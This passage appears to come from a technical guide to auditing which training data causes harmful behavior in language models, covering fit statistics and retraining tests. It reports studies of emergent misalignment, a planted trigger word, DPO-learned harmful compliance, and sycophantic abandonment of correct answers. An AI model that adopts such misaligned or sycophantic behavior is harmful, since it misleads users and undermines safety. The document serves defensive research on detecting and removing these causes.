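A correlation doesn't change if every prediction is too small by the same factor, and a rank correlation can also stay high when the errors are uneven. Suppose an auditor predicts that four removals will lower the rate of harmful answers by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and the actual falls are 1, 2, 3 and 40 points. The rank correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.80, although the last prediction is ten times too small. Koh and colleagues also found high rank correlations for summed influences despite large absolute errors.

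Correlation is enough for deciding which documents to read first, but the auditor also needs the slope and the typical error in the outcome's own units to predict what a deletion will achieve. The slope is especially helpful because it distinguishes a surrogate that consistently underestimates effects, which the auditor may be able to correct, from one with scattered errors.

### Dividing by the wrong total

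Saunshi and colleagues' estimate of the interactions' weight, described earlier, requires pairs of related subsets at several values of ρ, the probability that a unit's status carries over from one subset to the other. They also prove a bound that needs only one value. Let h be the average of v(S)v(S′) divided by the average of v(S)². Then

(weight of the interactions) / (average of v(S)²) ≤ (1 − h) / (1 − ρ²).

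This follows from the earlier expansion in powers of ρ. Every interaction loses at least a fraction 1 − ρ² of its weight, so the total loss, 1 − h, is at least 1 − ρ² times the interactions' share.

If two mostly different training sets give similar outcomes, h is close to 1 and the bound is small. h was above 0.9 for about 44% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. This seems to explain why additive surrogates often fit well. But the bound has the same flaw as the researchers' estimate, because its denominator includes the square of the average outcome.

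The four sources at p = 0.9 show how misleading this can be. With ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.02, which looks like an excellent fit even though interactions account for 82% of the variance. A surrogate that always predicted the average would also leave only 0.02 of this total unexplained. The ratio depends on where zero is, so adding 5 to every positive margin would shrink it without changing how any unit affects the model.

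An auditor can avoid the problem by subtracting the average outcome first. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of related subsets, and s the interactions' share of the variance. Single-unit terms keep a fraction ρ of their weight and interactions keep at most ρ², so r is at most ρ(1 − s) + ρ²s. Rearranging gives

s ≤ (ρ − r) / (ρ(1 − ρ)),

which is 2 − 4r when ρ = 0.5. For the four sources at p = 0.9, r is 0.294 and the bound is 0.82, almost exactly the true share. The price is precision, because any error in r is multiplied by four. With 600 pairs of subsets, the number Saunshi and colleagues used for each ρ, the standard error of the bound would be roughly 0.15. Run-to-run noise also lowers r and makes interactions look larger. The researchers reduced it by training with ten random seeds on every subset, which brought the total to 12,000 networks for each value of ρ.

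The choice of denominator also makes one of their findings harder to interpret. The additive fit was best for images that the networks got confidently right or wrong, and much worse for images with an average margin near zero. Part of this pattern may be an artifact, since a large average margin inflates the denominator. It is still a concern for auditors, because removing data is more likely to change a model's answer when the model sometimes complies with a prompt and sometimes refuses. A poor fit on such prompts matters more than a good fit on the many prompts that the model always refuses.

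### Averages that cover up bad cases

A single correlation computed across many prompts can be high even if the surrogate does not predict the effects of removal at all. Suppose one prompt has margins around +5 and another has margins around −5, and choosing a different training subset typically moves either by 1. A surrogate that predicts each prompt's average regardless of the subset has a correlation of 0.98 with the pooled outcomes. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a correlation for each image and then averaging. But an average of 0.7 could still include prompts with a correlation near zero, so the auditor should see the full distribution of per-prompt correlations.

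Errors can also be concentrated in particular combinations of units. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, developed a check for this in audits of bias. They studied how language models judge people with several identities, and asked whether the judgment of a combination departs from the sum of the effects of its parts. Identities aren't units that a developer can remove, but the additive model has the same form. The researchers generated 10,000 descriptions of fictional Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste, and had 13 open models answer up to 82 questionnaire items about each person. For each model, they then did the following:

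1. They fitted an additive regression with one coefficient for every value of every attribute.
2. For each pair of values, such as transgender and queer, they averaged the residuals of everyone with both. The size of this average is the distance between the pair's cell and its additive prediction.
3. They flipped the signs of the residuals at random, added them back to the fitted values, and repeated the first two steps. Doing this 2,000 times shows how large the distances become by chance when the effects only add up.
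4. They flagged a cell if its standardized distance exceeded the largest one in at least 95% of the simulated datasets.

On average, 22 of 738 cells (3.0%) were flagged. A third of the flags were in the 12 cells that combine gender identity with sexual orientation. The additive model was therefore adequate almost everywhere but wrong in one small area. No overall fit statistic would have identified that area.

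The third step matters because it preserves the effects of the individual attributes. A common alternative shuffles identities among people, which removes every effect, to test whether a combination is further from the population average than either attribute alone. On synthetic data with no interactions, that procedure flagged 66 cells per dataset, compared with 0.09 for the new method. An auditor of training data would make the same mistake by shuffling outcomes among subsets, because the test would then detect whether any unit has an effect.

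An unflagged cell may still contain an interaction. The researchers didn't test 47 combinations of caste and class because each had fewer than 50 people. When they changed only the caste and class in otherwise identical descriptions, they found an interaction in 12 of the 13 models. False alarms are also possible. On synthetic answers rounded to a questionnaire's scale, the method flagged at least one cell in 20% of datasets without planted interactions, instead of the intended 5%, because rounding makes effects nonadditive. Auditors who score answers from 0 to 9 can expect some false alarms for the same reason.

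For the four sources at p = 0.5, the average residuals (outcome minus prediction) of the additive surrogate are:

| Pair | Both absent | Only one present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, or C and D | −0.19 | +0.19 | −0.19 |
| One of A and B with one of C and D | +0.06 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

The R-squared of 0.57 is an average over all of these cells. The breakdown shows that the errors are largest for the two redundant pairs, and that the surrogate overestimates the outcome when both members of a pair are missing. Each cell is also an average. The developer is considering deleting A and B while keeping C and D, and the residual for that case is −0.56, three times the average for its cell.

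### The noise ceiling

Training noise limits the correlation that even a perfect surrogate can achieve. Suppose each measured outcome is v(S) plus independent noise from the training run. Let σᵥ be the standard deviation of v across the test subsets and σₑ that of the noise. A surrogate that predicts v exactly has a covariance of σᵥ² with the measured outcomes, whose standard deviation is √(σᵥ² + σₑ²). Its correlation with them is therefore

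σᵥ / √(σᵥ² + σₑ²).

If signal and noise have equal variance, the highest possible correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the highest possible R-squared is 0.5. Averaging several runs per subset divides the noise variance by the number of runs.

| Noise variance relative to signal | 1 run | 4 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Equal | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Four times | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

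The auditor can estimate the ceiling by training twice on each test subset with different seeds and correlating the two sets of outcomes. This correlation is the square of the ceiling, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a ceiling of about 0.71. If the surrogate's correlation with single runs is 0.60, its correlation with the noise-free outcomes is about 0.60/0.71, or 0.85. The surrogate then misses about 28% of the variance in the noise-free outcomes. Squaring 0.60 without correcting for noise would put that figure at 64%.

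The ceiling on the correlation depends on how much the test subsets differ. If removing a random 1% of the data typically changes the rate of harmful answers by 1 percentage point and the noise is 3 points, the ceiling is 0.32. A correlation of 0.3 would then be close to the highest possible, although such small removals would test the surrogate poorly. Ablations of a fixed model have almost no noise, so their ceiling is close to 1 and noise can't explain a low correlation.

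Repeated runs are often scarce. In the fine-tuning experiment on sports and music, Heidari and colleagues repeated four of their 88 subsets with two more seeds each. The best single surrogate left about a third of the variance unexplained, and four subsets are too few to estimate how much of that was noise.

Testing on few subsets also makes the measured correlation uncertain. With 30 subsets, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. An auditor should therefore be skeptical of small differences between methods, even when both methods score well below the ceiling.

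### Precision and its confounds

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows that precision can mislead even when the researcher knows the right answer. The study used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to produce the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, some of the model's responses received a bonus for containing "QZXBT". Attribution methods had to find these responses. The evaluation software, BehaviorTrace, compared the methods with controls that had no information about the behavior.

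| Precision | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behavior's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

A precision four times as high as chance does not show that attribution succeeded, because ranking by gradient size alone reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best method on two of the three seeds. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning, regardless of what it was learning. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when all of them earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with boosted responses tended to have larger gradients.

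Gradient similarity couldn't have done much better, because all the responses in a step shared one recorded gradient. Among early steps with a nonzero gradient, its precision rose to between 0.45 and 0.47, but chance was between 0.43 and 0.47, and the best possible precision was only 0.55 to 0.58. The higher precision was therefore a weaker result than the lower one. Precision can be interpreted only alongside the chance level and the highest value that the setup allows.

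Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each response in a new set generated from a model saved at step 100. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a response containing the nonsense word above one that lacks the word, given the same prompt, so guessing scores 0.5. On one seed, gradient similarity scored 0.67, but fluency, measured as the average log-probability of the words in the response, scored 0.72. By this point, 82% to 93% of the responses contained the word, so those without it were unusual and the model gave them low probabilities. Fluency did at least as well as every gradient method compared on the same responses.

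With fluency controlled for, the results were unstable:

| Score after controlling for fluency | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behavior's gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Seed 1 alone would have suggested that similarity works and size doesn't, and seed 0 alone would have suggested the opposite. Even generating new responses from the same seed-1 model lowered the similarity score from 0.62 to 0.53, no longer distinguishable from guessing. The confidence intervals didn't reflect variation between seeds or between sets of responses because each came from resampling a single set.

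The methods failed even though there was a cause to find. In an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonus applied throughout training, Nautiyal retrained the model without the boosted responses. The share of 20 test prompts that elicited the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds, while removing an equal number of other responses at random changed nothing. The smallest fall is only three prompts, but the contrast with random removal was consistent. On the first seed, the word still appeared on about 65% of the prompts after retraining, because the model had seen ten examples of the association before reinforcement learning began.

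A narrower signal, the gradient for the nonsense word alone, held on all three seeds. It pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from the model's real responses, with a cosine similarity between 0.11 and 0.30. The similarity was near zero or negative for a target built by artificially placing the word at the start of a reply. Scoring only the words that carry a behavior may therefore work better than scoring whole responses. But this evidence comes from one small model and one planted word, and many harmful behaviors have no single word to look for.

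### Figures to ask for

An auditor who receives attribution scores should ask for these figures as well:

- The typical error in the outcome's own units, for held-out random subsets and separately for every proposed removal that the developer has tested.
- R-squared and the slope at the fitting rate, and again on subsets that keep about as much data as the proposed removal would.
- The rank correlation of summed scores and, if the scores came from a nonlinear surrogate, that of its direct predictions.
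- The distribution of correlations across prompts, with the prompts on which the model wavers reported separately.
- Average residuals for pairs of units, with the number of subsets in each cell.
- The noise ceiling, the number of repeated runs behind it, and a confidence interval for the correlation.
- For precision, the chance level, the highest achievable value, and the results of ranking by gradient size and by fluency.
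- All of the main results for several training seeds and, where the model generates the test responses, for several fresh sets of them.

If the developer can supply only one of these, the error on the proposed removal is the most useful, because only that error directly measures the prediction the audit will rely on.

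## Testing an attribution of harmful behavior by intervening

Even when a surrogate fits well, a high score is only correlational evidence that a unit caused the behavior. An auditor can test for causation by changing the training data and retraining the model. Removing the attributed examples tests how much of the behavior depends on them. Training only on them, or adding them to other data, tests how much of the behavior they can produce.

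Removal and addition can give opposite results, as the four-source example shows.

| Sources | After removing them | After training only on them |
|---|---|---|
| A | Behavior remains | No behavior |
| A and B | Behavior ends | No behavior |
| A and C | Behavior remains | Behavior appears |
| A, B and C | Behavior ends | Behavior appears |

If an auditor only removed A and C, the behavior would persist, although these two sources together can produce it without any others. Training only on A and B would not produce the behavior, although removing both ends it.

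### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have run both tests most thoroughly on emergent misalignment, in which harmful behavior learned from narrow fine-tuning spreads to other topics. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code went on to advocate enslaving humans. Emergent misalignment is a good test case for attribution because the behavior is serious, the harmful data are known and fine-tuning takes little compute.

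Paulo and colleagues asked whether all the harmful examples contribute equally. They used three datasets of bad advice about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 training examples and 100 held out. In most experiments they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, for one pass over the data. A typical high-scoring example advises someone returning to work to explain a career gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. A typical low-scoring example recommends a beginner's course to an experienced engineer who asked for an advanced one.

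Because a judge's verdict isn't differentiable, the researchers sampled ten answers to each test prompt from the misaligned model and weighted each answer's gradient by its judge score minus the prompt's average score. Features that all the answers share, such as being in English, then tend to cancel. The researchers scored the training examples with EK-FAC and with plain gradient similarity, which did almost as well.

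They tested the scores by retraining. The 12 models per condition combined four initializations with three data orders. Below are the two removals reported earlier, with random selections for comparison, all for career advice:

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | About 45% |
| Without a random 20% | About 45% |
| Without the 20% with the highest scores | About 40% |
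| Without the 20% with the lowest scores | Almost 55% |
| Only a random 5% | Slightly more than with all the data |

The rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% of the harmful data was selected. The researchers also trained on each tenth of the ranking separately. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower for the lowest tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points higher for the highest tenth. In between, the rate mostly rose with the scores, so the ranking is informative throughout.

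### Why the results are not additive

Under an additive surrogate, the average outcome for random subsets changes linearly with the share of data kept, from b, the rate with none of the bad advice, to the rate for the full dataset. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned, so b is at most 5%. With b = 5%, the surrogate predicts a rate of 7% for a random 5% of the examples and 37% for a random 80%, but both produced about 45%.

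Inaccurate scores can't explain the discrepancy, because every list of scores with the same total gives the same straight line. Too little training can't explain it either, because one pass over 5% of the data is about 18 steps, compared with 369 for the full dataset, which should have made the small subset less effective. Most of the examples are therefore redundant.

The results for low-scoring examples also contradict additivity. Removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised the misalignment rate by almost 10 points, so an additive surrogate would assign that fifth a total effect of about −10 points. It would then predict that training only on those examples makes a model safer than no fine-tuning. But models trained only on low-scoring examples still became misaligned. Whether these examples raise or lower misalignment therefore depends on whether the worse advice is also in the training data.

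A simple model explains much of this. It assumes that, once there are enough examples, the rate depends on their average severity. If that average is 45 for the full dataset, 40 without the top fifth, and 55 without the bottom fifth, then the top fifth must have a severity of 65 and the bottom fifth a severity of 5. The model correctly predicts that random subsets of any reasonable size behave like the full dataset. It also predicts a wide gap between the top and bottom examples, though the bottom ones did more harm than a severity of 5 would suggest.

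In such a model, a negative score means only that an example is milder than average. Influence scores are relative in a similar way. When training reaches a minimum, the examples' gradients add up to zero, and so do their influence scores. In the earlier example with 100 values, 25 scores of −0.03 and 75 of +0.01 cancel exactly. A dataset in which every example is harmful can therefore have many negative scores, and the sum of all the scores predicts that deleting the whole dataset would change nothing. One pass of fine-tuning doesn't reach a minimum, so the cancellation is only approximate here, but a low score still isn't evidence that an example is harmless.

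Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that influence scores can't reveal interactions between examples. Their retraining results can, because they include subsets of very different sizes.

### Simple baselines and other models' scores

An attribution method that uses gradients should do better than reading the data. Paulo and colleagues compared theirs with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. Removing the 20% of the career advice that WildGuard rated most harmful didn't change the misalignment rate significantly, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. The influence scores therefore reflected something that WildGuard's ratings didn't, but it isn't clear what, because the scores correlated only moderately with how wrong or overconfident the advice was.

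The classifier's disadvantage mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard then separated good from bad almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC did. The mixed data is closer to what most auditors face, because they have to find a harmful minority in ordinary data.

A simple baseline can outperform more complex methods by a wide margin. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model.

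| How they chose what to remove | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of changes in activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0% |

The probe is a linear classifier on the model's activations. The judge, which uses only the text, did best. EK-FAC left fewer harmful examples in the data than comparing activations did, but the retrained model gave misaligned answers twice as often. With 800 answers per condition, sampling error is only about one percentage point, though differences between training runs could explain part of the gap. Measuring the share of harmful examples a method finds is therefore a poor substitute for retraining the model.

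Scores also transfer imperfectly between models. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the scoring with different seeds of one model, the scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen or Llama models moved the misalignment rate in the right direction, but generally by less than filtering with OLMo's own scores did. Models from the same family were not reliably better substitutes.

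### Harm with an identifiable source

Attribution works best when the model learns the behavior from a limited part of the data. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on four datasets that were each half harmful and half normal. They measured each example's influence on a concept, represented by a direction in the model's activations, rather than on particular answers. Removing the most influential examples substantially lowered an "evil" score assigned by a judge, and training only on those examples raised it. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a selected subset gave a score about ten times as high.

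A faster version skips gradients and measures how far each example's activations point in the concept's direction. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with almost 20 minutes for influence functions. It sometimes failed on a dataset of math mistakes, which have little obvious connection to evil. On a real dataset of human-written conversations, the 5% it ranked safest taught the model to follow instructions as well as the full dataset did, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. But harm also increased with the amount of data, so the fair comparison is with a random 5%, not the full dataset.

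Those harmful datasets were synthetic, but in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a problem that arose by accident. During direct preference optimization (DPO), an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, learned to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the harmful answers and the earlier refusals, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference.

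Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. The researchers built the probe from synthetic prompts and tested the retrained models on 120 prompts from real users, so the result doesn't depend on reusing the same prompts. The probe beat a language model judge and a gradient method when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both did better than the probe at the smallest number of removed pairs tested, so an auditor who tried only one number could have picked the wrong method.

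Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the same pairs reduced the behavior by 78%. This is weaker evidence about what the original pairs contributed, because the swapped pairs also train the model to refuse. Dropping every pair that involved any of four source models reduced the behavior by 84%. If the 20 source models had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the data, so an auditor should compare the 84% reduction with the effect of randomly removing that much data rather than with the 30,000-pair filter.

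### Behavior spread across the data

The same method failed on a different behavior in the next generation of the model. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the researchers found no examples of this behavior in the training data. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's method did not solve the problem. They also used another method to select the 25,000 pairs expected to promote sycophancy most. With the original training settings, a model trained only on these pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

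*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a second attempt with refined probes, in which removing 30,000 pairs reduced the behavior only slightly. Despite both results, the data did cause the behavior. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the chosen answer and a much smaller, less sycophantic model had written the rejected one. Blank and colleagues measured a rate of 35% when they trained only on these pairs, and 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. The cause was a difference between the two source models that was too faint to identify in any single pair but consistent across more than 100,000 of them.

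Treating each half of the dataset as a unit reveals both the main cause and an interaction, whereas an auditor who treated each pair as a unit would have found almost nothing. The other half, in which GPT-4.1 selected answers from many models, raised sycophancy when used alone. Adding it to the first half, along with a small set of multi-turn conversations, lowered the sycophancy rate from 35% to 32%. That difference may be noise, but it resembles the effect of the low-scoring advice, which caused harm when used alone but diluted the harm when mixed with worse data.

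Some behaviors may be difficult to remove because the model acquired them before fine-tuning. In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee examined seven habits of a chat model, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of the fine-tuning data was rarely better than removing the same amount at random. Training only on coding problems brought out many of the same habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings out. Refusal was the exception. Targeted removal weakened it, coding problems alone did not produce it, and adding the high-scoring examples to the coding problems brought it back. Removal and addition together are much stronger evidence than either test alone.

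### Adding and rewriting examples

An addition test can fail because the examples are in the wrong form. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment. These activations are correlational evidence, and the documents came from a public collection that may differ from the models' training data. The researchers then turned the documents into pairs of prompts and answers and fine-tuned models on them. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time.

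Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote based on the same documents produced a rate of 10.4%, with fewer than 10% incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% in the same model and setting. The content therefore mattered, but so did either the format or the machine-written style. The failure with human-written text does not rule out those documents as a cause, because pretraining on a document may affect a model differently from brief fine-tuning on it.

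Another option is to rewrite the influential examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting examples, doubling their weight and replacing their answers. The experiments mostly tested whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, but the comparison was repeated for refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the refusal results for one benchmark of jailbreak prompts, where a higher score is safer and the unmodified model scored 0.79. "Helpful" examples are those that influence functions identified as strengthening refusal, and "harmful" ones are those identified as weakening it.

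| Intervention | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Double the weight | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Replace answers to encourage refusal | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Replace answers to discourage refusal | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Deleting or reweighting examples has nearly the same effect for all three groups, even though influence scores are supposed to predict those effects. Rewriting has large effects, but it tests what the model can learn from new answers to those prompts, not what it learned from the original answers. In the last row, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the helpful ones, so the attribution added little on this benchmark. The gap was much larger on another benchmark (0.42 compared with 0.63). An auditor can use rewriting to look for a fix, but its effects are weak evidence of what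 originally caused the behavior.

### Testing learned features

Researchers have run similar tests on the features inside misaligned models, where interventions don't require retraining. They usually steer the model by adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier two-step method from OpenAI. The first step selected the features whose activations changed most during a problematic fine-tuning, which is correlational evidence. The second step used steering to test which of these features affect misalignment.

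Vetter and colleagues' results show why the second step is necessary. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful and harmless versions of the same kind of advice, and selected about 30 features per model that had changed and seemed relevant. Only 20% of these caused misalignment when the researchers steered an aligned model toward them, and the size of a feature's change didn't predict its effect. But steering toward one of the successful features made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

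As a control, the researchers also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from those that had changed most. The random features' best misalignment rates averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected features, so steering in general doesn't explain the effect.

As with training data, a feature that can produce a behavior may not be necessary for it. Subtracting the features that induced the most misalignment in two of the models didn't reliably suppress it in misaligned models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* similarly reports that misaligned models behaved well again when certain features that fine-tuning had weakened were strengthened. But suppressing many of the same features in the original model made it misaligned only to a limited extent. This could be because the features are redundant safeguards, so restoring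 one may be enough to prevent misalignment, but the others remain when one is removed. To check this, an auditor would have to suppress several features together, much as Shah and colleagues ablated 25 filters at once to repair a backdoor.

### Designing the test

For training data, a good test of an attribution includes the following:

- **Removal and training-only arms.** The auditor trains without the highest-scoring examples and also only on them, and does the same for the lowest-scoring examples. In the bad-advice experiments, removal alone would have made the low-scoring examples look protective.
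- **Random sets of the same size.** Removing any data can change a behavior, as the random removal in the financial-advice experiment did. Nautiyal used the same control when removing responses that contained a planted word. Drawing a new random set for each run prevents the result from depending on one unusual draw.
- **A simple baseline.** A classifier or a language model judge should choose the same number of examples. If it does equally well, the auditor has no reason to rely on a more complicated score.
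- **Several sizes.** Testing 1%, 5% and 20%, for example, can reveal whether the effect grows in proportion to the data or levels off.
- **Held-out prompts.** The prompts that measure the behavior should differ from those used to calculate the scores. Paulo and colleagues got similar results when they calculated scores from only half of their test questions, which suggests that their method hadn't just fitted those questions.
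- **Repeated seeds.** Every arm needs several runs with different initializations and data orders, preferably the same ones in each arm.

The earlier advice about choosing a fixed number of training steps or passes, keeping near-duplicates together and running two-by-two removals applies here too.

With three sizes and four ways of choosing examples (highest scores, lowest scores, random and the baseline), there are 12 removal arms and 12 training-only arms, plus one with all the data. At 12 runs each, that is 300 runs, which may be feasible for a fine-tuning dataset with a few thousand examples. The auditor can reduce this to 156 runs by keeping 12 runs per arm for the most important size and the full dataset, and using three per arm for the other sizes. At those other sizes, the auditor should then expect to detect only large effects.

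### How many runs are enough

The standard error of the difference between two arms is

τ √(2/r),

where τ is the standard deviation between runs and r is the number of runs in each arm. If τ is 5 percentage points and r is 12, the standard error is 5 × √(2/12), or about 2 points. The last column of the table gives the size of the true difference that a standard test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference.

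| Runs per arm | Standard error | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 points | 15 points |
| 6 | 2.9 points | 9 points |
| 12 | 2.0 points | 6 points |
| 24 | 1.4 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 1.0 point | 3 points |

If the runs in the bad-advice experiments varied this much, the 5-point fall after removing the highest-scoring fifth would be about 2.4 standard errors. That is reasonable evidence of an effect, but a repeat experiment would fail to detect a true difference of this size about one time in three. The rise of almost 10 points after removing the lowest-scoring fifth would be nearly five standard errors, which is much stronger evidence.

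Collecting more answers from each model helps less than training more models. The sampling error calculated earlier for 440 answers was 2.4 points. Eliminating it would lower the standard deviation only from 5 to about 4.4, because errors combine by adding their variances rather than their standard deviations.

Using the same seeds in both arms can help more. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference with 12 runs falls from 2.0 to 1.4 points, the same as with 24 unpaired runs. Combining four initializations with three data orders gives 12 runs, but they aren't necessarily independent. If the initialization determines most of the variation, the auditor effectively has closer to four independent runs.

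Testing several sizes also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one is about 23%, so the auditor should name the main comparison in advance. A result that isn't significant also needs a confidence interval. If 12 runs per arm show no difference, the 95% interval still extends about 4 points in each direction, so the removed examples could account for a fall almost as large as the one Paulo and colleagues measured.

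## Matching each audit claim to the evidence it needs

Evidence that supports one claim in an audit report may not support another. An auditor who removes twenty documents and sees the behavior decrease can report that decrease, but can't conclude that the other documents are harmless. In the table below, a claim passes if the check does not refute it.

| Claim | Estimator | Check that could refute it | If it passes | If it fails |
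|---|---|---|---|---|
| These units contribute | Datamodel or Banzhaf scores | Remove them together and compare with random removals of the same size | At least one of them contributes | They had no detectable effect here, but may have substitutes |
| Removing them lowers the behavior by 10 points | Predicted group effect | Retrain without them, with several seeds | The measured fall and its interval, for this training recipe | The measured fall replaces the prediction |
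| The rest is harmless | Effects of the rest in many contexts | Train on the rest alone, and add it to sets that lack the main suspects | No effect above a stated size in the contexts tested | Something in the rest contributes |
| This component is responsible | Single and joint ablation effects | Ablate it on harmful and harmless prompts, look for backups, and restore it into a run without the behavior | The behavior depends on it in this model, on these prompts | The damage is general, or other components can do the same job |
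| No training data explains the behavior | Group effects of whole sources and training stages | Train without each source or stage, and on each alone | None of the groupings tested accounts for the behavior | A source or stage does account for it, even if no single document does |

If removing a group together ends the behavior, that implicates the group but doesn't show that each member contributed. For example, removing A, B and the recipes in source E together ends the behavior, even though E had nothing to do with it. To implicate one member, the auditor has to add it back on its own or leave it in while removing the others.

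The last claim in the table is never literally true of a language model, because an untrained model produces random text. Developers who make this claim usually mean that they searched the data and found nothing. In the sycophancy experiments, removing the highest-ranked pairs barely reduced sycophancy, even though training on one half of the dataset alone reproduced it.

### Why clearing takes more than implicating

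An auditor can show that source A contributes by finding one set of other sources where adding A changes the behavior. This takes two outcomes, one with A and one without. Showing that A never contributes requires the same comparison for every set of other sources. With four sources in total, that means 8 comparisons, which use all 16 outcomes. With 1,000 sources, it means 2^999 comparisons. Each comparison can show only that an effect is probably smaller than some amount, not that it is exactly zero.

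Sampling can miss effects that occur only in rare combinations of documents. If an auditor tests A in n random sets and it makes no difference in any of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that A matters in fewer than about 3/n of all sets. Lowering this bound to 1% takes 300 comparisons, or 600 training runs. A document that has an effect only alongside nine particular others matters in one set in 512 at p = 0.5, so an auditor making 300 comparisons would miss the effect more often than not.

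Training once on the suspected data and once on everything else isn't enough to show that the other data is harmless. Suppose that the training data contains only A, B and C, and the auditor suspects A and C. Training on A and C produces the behavior, and training on B alone doesn't. But if B and C together also produce it, the model will still learn the behavior after the developer deletes A.

An auditor can clear units with less work by assuming that no unit suppresses the behavior, because a Shapley or Banzhaf value of zero is then enough. The report should state that assumption. Without it, it is safer to report that removing the remaining sources changed the behavior by less than, say, 2 points, and to list the sets in which the auditor tested this.

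### An audit of the four sources

Suppose the developer of the four-source model trains it once on all the data and then once without each source. The behavior occurs every time. The developer submits four leave-one-out scores of zero and concludes that none of the sources is responsible.

The auditor first compares these scores with influence functions, which also give zero for every source. This agreement confirms little, because both methods measure what happens close to the full training set. The total effect of the data is a better comparison. When the auditor trains a model without any of the four sources, the behavior disappears. The scores add up to 0 but the sources together have an effect of 1, so this one run is enough to reject the developer's conclusion. The auditor then removes each pair of sources in turn.

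| Sources removed | Subsets | Behavior predicted by the developer's scores | Measured behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any one | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B, or C and D | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Any other pair | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The developer's own runs now help to implicate the sources. The model trained without A and B doesn't show the behavior. Adding A back gives the developer's run without B, which does, so A contributes. The same reasoning applies to B, C and D. The auditor rewrites the conclusion:

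> Each of the four sources can contribute to the behavior, so none is harmless. Removing any one source left the behavior unchanged, but removing A and B together ended it, as did removing C and D together. Removing any other pair did not end it. These results apply to this training recipe and these test prompts.

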